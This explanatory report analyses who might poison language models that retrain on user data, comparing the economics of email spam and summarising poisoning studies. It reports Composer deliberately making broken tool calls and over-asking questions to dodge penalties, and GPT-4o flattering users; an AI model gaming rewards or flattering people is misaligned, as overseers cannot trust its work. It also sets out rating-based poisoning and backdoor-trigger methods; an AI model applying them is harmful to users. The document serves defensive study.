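# Who would try to manipulate language models that learn from deployment, and why

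## How does a deployed language model learn, and where can outsiders reach it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do the tools that write code in many programmers' editors. Their developers regularly retrain the models, partly on users' conversations, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the code suggestions they keep or discard. Updating a model with data from its real use is called learning from deployment.

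Developers like data from deployment because it records what people actually want, but it also lets strangers influence a product that other people use. Somebody who wanted a model to recommend a brand, repeat a political claim or write insecure code could try to supply data or feedback that pushes it that way, which security researchers call poisoning. Whether anyone would bother depends on who they are and what they want, but first on which parts of an assistant outsiders can influence.

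### What training changes

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Training adjusts the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Each round of training shifts the weights slightly to make suitable continuations, such as "right" or "around", more probable, and over millions of sentences the predictions become good. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the sentences. Their influence is spread over the weights, so a developer can't remove a sentence from the model just by looking it up and deleting it.

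That first stage, pre-training, gives a model that can continue a text. A second stage, post-training, makes it behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order: the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring responses more likely. In its simplest form the change is

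$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the model's response, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to that response. The reward is $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable. The update makes responses that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

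When user reactions feed the reward, the user in this formula writes $x_i$ and influences $r_i$, but the model writes $y_i$. An outsider therefore can't insert text directly by this route. They have to get the model to produce the behaviour they want at least some of the time, and then reward it. Their contribution is also one term in a sum over everyone's contributions.

Developers save a model's weights during training, and a saved version that can be deployed is called a checkpoint. People who use an assistant are talking to a checkpoint.

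### Weights, retrieval and memory

Assistants often seem to learn when their weights haven't changed, such as when they recall a job the user mentioned last month or cite this morning's news. They recall the job through assistant memory, which consists of notes about one user that the assistant rereads later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it as it would an attached file. The news comes from retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents when the user asks a question and gives their text to the model along with the question.

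All three can change what an assistant tells people, so an outsider has three possible targets. They differ a good deal in reach.

| Target | Who sees the effect | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Potentially every user of the model | Until later training overwrites it | Retrain, or go back to an older checkpoint |
| Retrieval | Users whose questions bring up the page | While the search system finds and selects the page | Remove the page or rank it lower |
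| Assistant memory | One user | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note |

The weights stand out in the last column. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That's right about precise removal, but a developer who notices the problem can still restore the previous checkpoint and lose whatever else the new one had learned.

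People also speak of "memory poisoning" when a company plants a favourable note in someone's assistant, and of poisoned search results. Those attacks change what the model reads, while "poisoning" without a qualifier means an attack on the weights. The difference matters for any forecast because evidence that somebody has manipulated retrieval is not yet evidence that they have changed, or tried to change, a model's weights.

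### Most chatbots do not learn during a conversation

A checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in service. A user who corrects a mistake often gets better answers for the rest of the chat, but only because the correction is still in the text the model is reading. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), a paper on learning from chat logs, notes that the improvement disappears once the feedback is gone.

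Developers have reasons for keeping it this way. Neural networks tend to overwrite old material when they learn new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that safety training could be overwritten too, because it sits in the same weights as everything else. Another reason is the risk of manipulation. According to Transformer, bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated every time it received feedback.

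At the start of 2026 some people expected this to change soon. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicting that continual learning (learning that carries on after release) would be solved "in a satisfying way" within the year. Google researchers had by then built Titans, a design in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen, and a model called HOPE, which had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial system. In March *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposed a loop in which a model draws lessons from its experience in use, trains on them and is deployed again. It described ordinary practice as deploying a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its interactions.

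As of November 2026, no leading lab appears to have announced a general chatbot whose weights change during a conversation. The closest is Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model weekly from real use, and AIGazine describes a weekly cycle of deployment, feedback collection, learning and testing. Both accounts are secondhand and should be treated with some caution. Even if they are accurate, they describe weekly releases rather than learning during a conversation, and the improvements could come from the software around the model as well as from its weights.

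Transformer tells its readers that praising a model in a chat has no effect on its weights. This is true of the checkpoint that receives the praise, but the praise can end up in the training data for the next one. Outsiders have to influence the model through that data, and they have three main ways to do so, which differ mostly in speed.

### The slow route: text on the public web

The oldest way for outsiders to influence a model's weights is to publish text on a web page or forum, where it may be used to train a future model. This requires no account with an AI company. OpenAI trains on publicly available web pages, forums and blogs, as well as on data from partners, users and its own trainers. Its crawler, GPTBot, may collect any page whose owner has not opted out.

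OpenAI says it filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information, and takes steps to remove duplicates. Removing duplicates makes it less effective to publish the same text a thousand times. The publisher also has to wait for a new model and can't control how much the text will influence it relative to the rest of the training data.

A web page can influence an assistant's answers through retrieval before it reaches a model's training data. The same propaganda article might appear in an assistant's search results this week and in the training data of next year's model. If an assistant repeats the article's claims, the answer alone doesn't show whether they came from retrieval or training. Asking again with web search and memory switched off is a better test, because the model's answer then comes only from its weights and the conversation itself.

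### The periodic route: ratings, conversations and the flattery episode

Companies also gather conversations and ratings and use them to prepare new versions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example of this process and of how it can go wrong without an attacker. Between the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training.

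One of these updates, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days before this account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

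The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the other results were good. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

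It is unknown how much of this was due to the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode shows that ratings from ordinary users can help shift a leading assistant's behaviour for everyone, and that the shift can get through testing. One reason it got through is that OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, among other things, so training and testing both relied partly on user approval. This problem seems fairly general, since a fault that pleases raters will look like an improvement in both.

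Many people like flattery, so they pushed the model in the same direction without coordinating. An attacker, such as a group promoting a brand of mattress, would have to create that pressure itself. But OpenAI could spot the flattery in a weekend because it shows up in all sorts of conversations, and a change that appeared only when people asked about mattresses would be much harder to notice. OpenAI has since promised tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. This helps most with faults that somebody has thought to look for.

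### The fast route: Cursor's five-hour loop

The shortest published path from user behaviour to new weights belongs to Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its own model, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. Cursor first tried what it calls real-time reinforcement learning on Tab, another of its models, and then applied a similar approach to Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

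1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service and collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with it.
2. Its software converts the users' reactions into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of those rewards, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
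5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day. The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. With a slower cycle, Cursor would be training its current model on reactions to an older one.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measure user reactions, which the loop also trains on. They are decent evidence that the loop moves the model toward what its users reward, but weaker evidence about whether the code got better in ways users don't notice.

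Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which the model learned to collect reward without doing the work. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing structured requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a bad score by making a broken call on a task it would probably fail, and it learned to do this on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

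In both cases, ordinary training exposed gaps between what Cursor wanted and what its software measured, without anyone attacking the system. A person who understood such a gap could exploit it deliberately. The simplest method wouldn't need a technical flaw, because a user could keep bad code without complaining and the software would record them as satisfied.

In its defence, Cursor argues that live users judge a model more strictly than a simulation does. They are trying to get work done and object when the model cheats, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is persuasive when a model finds a shortcut by accident among honest users, but it doesn't apply to users who lie, because it depends on sincere reactions.

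Two other features of the loop do hinder an attacker. First, Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data, so a few fake customers would have little effect. Second, Cursor tests the model before every release. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, describes CursorBench as a set of tasks from the company's own engineering sessions. These tasks should reveal a general decline in quality, but it is less clear that they would reveal a new tendency to favor one software library.

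The five-hour cycle lets an attacker see quickly whether an attempt has worked, and try again. But honest users start to undo any effect in the next cycle, so the attacker might have to keep renewing it.

Cursor published those results for Composer 1.5 and has since changed models twice. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion weights, and did the main reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, so live data was an addition to a much larger body of training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the next version's gains to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. Later models may follow a different schedule, so the five-hour figure is best read as proof that a company can run such a loop commercially. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained its general model Grok 4.5 "alongside"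 it, but that doesn't establish that Grok learns from Cursor's users in the same way.

### Whose data gets in

Outsiders can reach the training data of most assistants through an ordinary consumer account. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* states that data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones, but users can switch it off. Google trains its generative models on Gemini chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to the August 2026 privacy answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*; in the March 2025 version, the equivalent setting was on by default for adults. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company uses consumer chats and coding sessions with Claude if the user allows it. BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a third-party summary from June 2026,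 reports that Grok trains on user data by default but lets users opt out. Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user turns its Privacy Mode off, according to the wording reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026).

Users' ratings often enter training data even when their other conversations don't. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Google likewise uses submitted feedback, along with up to 24 hours of recent chats, even when Keep Activity is off. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

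OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their commercial customers' data by default, although Anthropic makes an exception for feedback that a customer submits.

The companies wrote these rules to protect privacy, and they do almost nothing to prevent poisoning. An opt-out removes only the data of people who use it, and an attacker will leave sharing on. Each user or business that stays out shrinks the remaining pool, which slightly increases the attacker's share of it. Anthropic also separates ratings from user IDs before using them. This protects the raters' privacy, but it could make it harder to notice that a thousand ratings came from the same few accounts, unless the company checks for this beforehand.

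An attacker with an account can't be sure that their data will affect the model. The policies mostly state only that a company "may" use a conversation, without specifying which conversations survive filtering or how heavily ratings weigh against other signals. A marketer who puts up a web page can ask an assistant a question and see whether it cites the page. Someone who plants ratings in ChatGPT has to wait for a new version, and even if that version favours their product, they won't know whether the ratings contributed.

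## What does the economics of email spam predict?

Email spammers faced much the same choice as someone thinking of poisoning a language model. They could try to influence strangers cheaply, but nearly every attempt failed, so they had to decide whether the rare successes would pay for the rest. Outsiders know an unusual amount about their trade, because researchers infiltrated a spam network in 2008 and feuding pharmacy spammers later leaked each other's sales records. Some spammers also tried to manipulate spam filters that learn from their users, which is the nearest thing to a precedent for poisoning a language model.

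### The break-even condition

A spammer gains from sending one more message if

$$p\,m > c$$

where $p$ is the conversion rate (here, the share of messages that end in a sale), $m$ is the profit on a sale and $c$ is the cost of sending one more message.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares this with paper mail. Posting a million advertisements might cost $250,000 and bring 21,500 responses, or about $12 per response. If only one recipient in a million replied, the sender would lose money. Email makes $c$ so small that the same response rate can be profitable. As long as the condition holds, each extra message adds profit, so spammers do best by sending as many as they can.

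Before 2008 there was no well-documented public measurement of $p$, and guesses about spammers' income varied widely. An IBM employee had said that a single botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, was earning millions of dollars a day.

### What the Storm botnet earned

That botnet was called Storm, and Kanich and colleagues measured its sales by infiltrating it. Storm's master servers issued commands, proxy machines relayed them, and worker machines sent the email. An infected computer became a proxy if the rest of the internet could reach it, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own to serve as proxies and edited the commands that passed through them. The workers sent the spam they would have sent anyway, but its links now led to a copy of Storm's pharmacy site that the researchers ran.

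Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket. If they clicked "Checkout", they got an error page, and the researchers counted the click as a sale. Most of the requests came from automated visitors, such as security companies' crawlers, which the researchers had to filter out.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
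| Emails that reached a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88 over 26 days, and all but one contained "male-enhancement" products. That is roughly one sale for every 12.5 million emails. People were much more willing to accept something free. CCIED's *Spamalytics* web page reports that one in 265,000 fake greeting-card emails led somebody to run a program that would have infected their computer if it had been Storm's real version.

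The average purchase was worth about $98, and Kanich and colleagues assume that the spammer kept half and the pharmacy got the rest. The campaign's 28 sales therefore earned the spammer about $3.90 per million emails sent. Hiring somebody to send a million emails cost a little under $80, so anyone who paid that price would have lost about $19 of every $20 they spent.

Storm went on sending pharmacy spam, so its operators presumably paid far less. Kanich and colleagues think Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of mail providers as the emails that spread the infection, which only the owners had reason to send. The owners' victims supplied the computers and bandwidth, so another million emails cost the owners close to nothing. Their main expense was labour, which the researchers estimated at two or three good programmers.

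The researchers handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling up, they estimated that the whole botnet made $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, Storm would have made about $3.5 million a year if it never paused. The estimate is fragile because it rests on only 28 sales, and luck alone could have made the count 20 or 40. The 1.5% is also a guess, and some of the shoppers' cards might have failed. The researchers warned strongly against using their conversion rates in other contexts. But even if they were off by a factor of ten, Storm was not making millions a day.

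The main lesson for poisoning is that profit depends heavily on the attacker's cost, $c$. With the same emails and customers, spam was a decent business for people who owned a botnet but a hopeless one for people who rented.

### A few specialists on commission

Storm was one supplier in a larger market, whose size Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated in *Show Me the Money*. Most of the shops that spammers advertised numbered their orders in sequence, so a researcher could buy from the same shop twice and use the gap between the two order numbers to count the orders placed in between. From 156 such purchases, they estimated that seven leading pharmacies together received over 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software over 37,000. These are upper limits, because a shop usually issued the order number before it charged the card. Some of the businesses took in well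 over $1 million a month.

These businesses were affiliate programs. Each program's owners, known as sponsors, provided the website, the pills, the card processing and the customer service. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers by whatever means they liked and earned a commission on each sale.

In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied three of these programs using their internal databases, which the owners had leaked after falling out and hacking each other. The researchers couldn't rule out forgery, but the records included every order they had placed with the three programs for earlier studies. The sister programs GlavMed and SpamIt took in $81 million and $92 million between 2007 and April 2010. RX-Promotion took in $12 million in 15 months. Commissions were 30–40% of revenue.

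Very few affiliates earned much of this. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the site of the journalist who gave the researchers the databases, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of revenue and most of the others earned next to nothing. SpamIt had 484 affiliates. If its top tenth took a share in that range, the other 436 or so together brought in between $9 million and $23 million, and their commissions averaged roughly $6,000 to $21,000 each over nearly three years, before expenses. McCoy and colleagues found individual affiliates with more than $10 million in sales, and the affiliates included the operators of several of the best-known botnets, such as Storm.

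Sponsors could tolerate all this failure because they didn't pay for it. McCoy and colleagues say sponsors outsourced their "innovation risk" to hundreds of affiliates, who tried out ways of reaching customers at their own expense. The sponsor paid only for the ones that worked. The affiliates had some protection too, because if a program closed, a botnet's owner could start advertising for another program the next day.

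Repeat customers made each sale more valuable than the Storm figures imply. They provided 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's. Even if affiliates earned commission on every reorder, this would raise $m$ by about 60% at most, far too little to close a twentyfold gap, so which spammers survived still depended on how cheaply they could send.

A trade that depends on so few people can shrink quickly. Krebs on Security reports that worldwide spam fell sharply from late 2010, when the feud forced these pharmacy businesses to close, although spam's share of email had begun to rise slowly again by spring 2012.

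Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. The harm a poisoning attack would do is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will pay for it.

Some sellers gave up spam when cheaper advertising became available. Mitchell (2013), in *Why email spam is on the decline*, reports estimates by the security company Kaspersky that a click cost $4.45 through spam and about 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement. The Storm numbers make the $4.45 figure believable, since at $80 per million emails each visit to the copied pharmacy would have cost about $2.60. Kaspersky found that online stores that had previously used spam, many of them selling things like fake luxury goods, were advertising on Facebook instead.

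### When spammers attacked the filter

Spammers had to get past spam filters to reach customers. In the Storm study, only about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none reached the inbox at Hotmail. A spammer who got one in 1,000 past Gmail's filter would have reached fifteen times as many Gmail inboxes without sending any more email.

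Gmail's spam filter learned partly from its users. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that the filter kept a running reputation score for each sender, based on automatic classification and on clicks of the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Mail from senders with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. Google also used the clicks as training data when it inferred new filtering rules. Many users rarely or never clicked either button, and many hardly ever checked their spam folder for mistakes. Honest "Not Spam" votes were therefore scarce, which gave false ones more weight.

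In a laboratory experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made a learning spam filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. But for a service the size of Gmail, 1% is an enormous amount of mail, and a spammer would rather have a filter that still blocks other spammers' messages.

Spammers did try to corrupt the votes. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer, Boris Mizhen, and others. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), who ran safety services at Microsoft, alleges that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, the suit also named DeCaptcher.com, a service that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Mizhen had already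 settled an earlier Hotmail case for $2 million (Virus Bulletin, 2010). An associate used the votes as an excuse, arguing that the messages couldn't be spam because so many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes other spammers who automated the voting, using bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on the spam they received. The false votes let the spammers' machines send for longer before the filter cut them off.

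Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that capable people thought the method worth trying, and the repetition suggests that somebody expected it to be profitable. It is much weaker evidence that the method worked, because Bursztein doesn't report how many accounts took part or whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through.

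Bursztein recommends some defences that would also suit a language model. A developer can limit how many training examples any one user contributes, though attackers usually get around this by using more accounts. It can also give less weight to reports from people who submit many. Before releasing a new filter, it can run the old and new filters on the same mail and look at where they disagree. It can refuse to release a filter that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

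People also used feedback to hurt others. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app. He concludes that attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content. The record supports this for app ratings and spam buttons, where an attacker soon sees a result. It is less clear that his conclusion holds for systems where the result is slow or invisible.

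### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with email spam works best for the supply of attacks. To rate a chatbot's answers in bulk, someone needs a script and accounts, which criminals already sell. Bursztein describes forums where people routinely trade accounts and internet addresses, a market that grew because websites limit what each user can do. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used programs to open thousands of accounts and had people solve the CAPTCHAs. Someone who sells false votes on email could probably sell false votes on chatbot answers without learning much new.

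A spammer who clicks "Not Spam" on their own message controls a complete training example, because they supply both the message and its label. But a ChatGPT user controls only the question and the rating, because the model writes the answer.

The bigger difference is how quickly attackers get feedback. Most visitors to the Storm researchers' pharmacy came within a day of the email, so a spammer could learn in about a day whether a new subject line sold more pills. Spammers also regularly tested whether their messages were getting through. The people who attacked Gmail's filter could do this too, so even the best precedent for poisoning comes from a system where attackers got quick feedback. Someone poisoning a general chatbot doesn't get feedback that quickly, though Cursor's five-hour loop comes much closer.

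This also affects what people can sell. Bursztein describes underground services that disguise malicious files so that antivirus programs miss them. Some of these services come with a warranty, which sellers can offer because a file either gets past today's antivirus programs or it doesn't. Nobody could honestly offer a warranty on an attempt to influence next spring's version of ChatGPT.

Commission has the same problem. When a spam recipient placed an order, the order identified the affiliate, so the sponsor knew whom to pay. If a chatbot starts recommending a pharmacy, customers may type in its name themselves, and the pharmacy can't tell which affiliate to pay. It could pay an agency based on how much more often the model mentions the pharmacy after an update. But the developer's own changes, a rival's efforts or a few good reviews could also affect how often that happens, so the pharmacy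 would sometimes pay for mentions the agency didn't cause. Without reliable commission, the client has to pay up front and bear the risk spam sponsors had passed to their affiliates.

The benefits can also go to other people. A spam email links to one shop, but a model that has learned to say that online pharmacies are safe helps every online pharmacy, including those that paid nothing. This matters less for someone promoting a single brand name or web address.

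A single successful poisoning attempt could be worth more than billions of spam emails, because a spam email has no further effect once its recipient deletes it, whereas a change in a model's weights can keep reaching all of the model's users. The low returns on spam therefore don't show that poisoning would have low returns. But spam does show that people accept a tiny success rate only when each attempt costs almost nothing. Whether a poisoning attempt costs that little depends on how much data it takes.

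### Predictions

If people who manipulate language models for money behave as spammers did, several things should follow.

1. Sellers should mostly leave the weights alone while an easier route is open. If a web page can get a product into an assistant's answers within days through retrieval, that is where their money should go, just as sellers of fake luxury goods moved to Facebook. Marketing agencies buying chatbot ratings in bulk while retrieval still worked would be evidence against this.

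2. Attempts on the weights should appear first in products that retrain quickly and show the results, such as code editors. The likeliest attackers are people with an existing income that a changed model would protect or increase, since the spammers who attacked Gmail already had something to sell.

3. Most of the effective work should come from a handful of operators who already control large numbers of accounts. Many others will try it, earn nothing and stop, so a count of attempts will exaggerate the number of serious adversaries.

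4. Paid attacks should aim at something only the client benefits from, such as a brand, a web address or the name of a software package. Since buyers can't easily check the results, a market in poisoning should also attract sellers who take the fee and do nothing.

5. Attempts should come in waves. Bursztein names two common triggers for new kinds of attack, the launch of a product or feature and a jump in what an attack can earn. When bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to mine it on cloud computers they hadn't paid for. A company that starts retraining its model every day, or an assistant that starts handling its users' shopping, could set off something similar.

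Reputable companies may avoid poisoning for reasons other than cost. McCoy and colleagues observe that few legitimate merchants would deal with spammers, which left spam to people selling things they couldn't easily advertise elsewhere. If poisoning gets the same reputation, its commercial users will probably be unlicensed pharmacies, fraudsters and the like, while better-known brands look for methods they can admit to.

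The condition is less informative about people who aren't trying to make money. A government can put its own value on $m$, wait a year for a result and carry on at a loss. The 4chan users who attacked CNN's app did it in their spare time and saw their ratings appear. Most of them would probably give up on a prank that had no visible result for months. We should therefore expect governments to be more willing than sellers to keep up an effort whose effect they can't measure, and pranksters to turn up in bursts, mainly where they can see what they have done.

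## How much effort does it take to shift a model's weights?

Spam was profitable only for people who could send another message for almost nothing. Whether poisoning is worthwhile similarly depends on how much data it takes and how hard that data is to supply. Researchers have measured the amount of data fairly well. In several experiments a few hundred examples changed a model's behaviour, and one determined person could produce that many in a week. The effort needed to get them into a company's training data is much harder to estimate, because researchers nearly always add the examples to the training data themselves.

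### What a user can do with prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can write prompts and rate replies but can't write the replies. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives the false one a thumbs up. The random choice matters because if the model never made the false statement, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, training would have little left to change. It is easy to get a model to make the false statement this way. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, and the two smaller models in the study did so 47% and 68% of the time.

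The researchers then simulated a developer training on such ratings. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available model with 7 billion weights, mainly with KTO, a method that uses a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Before the attack, the model chose the false answer to a two-option question 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that users would later ask.

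| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | Two options | 51–65% (5% before) |
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | Two options | 11% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | Two options | 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean | KTO | Two options | 73% (34% before) |
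| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | Two options | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | Free-form | 60% |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | KTO | Free-form | 16% |

With two options, a model that knew nothing would pick the false one half the time, so a score of 51% means the attack removed the model's confidence that wags don't exist without really convincing it that they do. The attack worked better with financial claims, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, partly because the small model was already prone to accept them.

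People rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from, so the free-form tests are more informative. When the researchers asked for a program that fetches data from a website, 60% of the poisoned model's answers switched off the check that the site is genuine. But when they asked open questions about the invented animals and financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even when as many as 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false claims in 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, than to replace what it knows with a new fact.

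The method of delivery probably matters too. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions straight into the training data, which a user can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of free-form answers. So this kind of training can teach new facts, but what the model learned from the attacker's contrived prompts mostly failed to carry over to normal questions.

Hillel and colleagues also tried a second training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferred. The model chose the false claim on about 11% of two-option questions and made it in 5% of free-form answers. They call these effects "comparable" to the KTO results. That is hard to accept for the two-option test, where the same data had produced 51–65% under KTO. It is also unclear whether the 11% is a total or an increase over the original model. The 5% fits their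 description better, because KTO had also mostly failed on invented facts at this scale.

Still, the study shows that ratings alone can change more than a model's tone, though not that they would do so in ChatGPT. It used small models trained on one fixed batch of data, with no filter for odd prompts and no other reward signals. Requests to choose randomly between two statements are odd, and a developer who looked for hundreds of them would probably find them.

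### The training method changes the price

DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, helps explain why poisoned pairs sometimes do so little. For one pair it is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives the probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the original. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two replies widens. Training can widen the gap by making the rejected reply less likely while the preferred one stays improbable, so the model may learn to prefer the attacker's reply without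 ever producing it.

In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were meant to make a model hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they seem not to have generalized reliably from them. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Poisoning direct preference optimization (DPO) can also have strong effects. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the preference data for a model that reads images and text produced a strong effect on two of three tasks by the second pass through the data, and the effect stayed strong through the fifth.

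An attacker with inside knowledge can succeed with much less corrupted data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They added a trigger to some prompts in a set of 42,537 human comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected replies, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers when the trigger was present. When they picked the comparisons at random, they had to corrupt 4–5% of the set, or roughly 1,700 to 2,100 comparisons. Earlier work had found a similar threshold, about 4%, for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores replies with a separate reward model. But when Pathmanathan and colleagues picked the comparisons with the most influence on training, corrupting 0.5% of the set, or about 212 comparisons, was enough.

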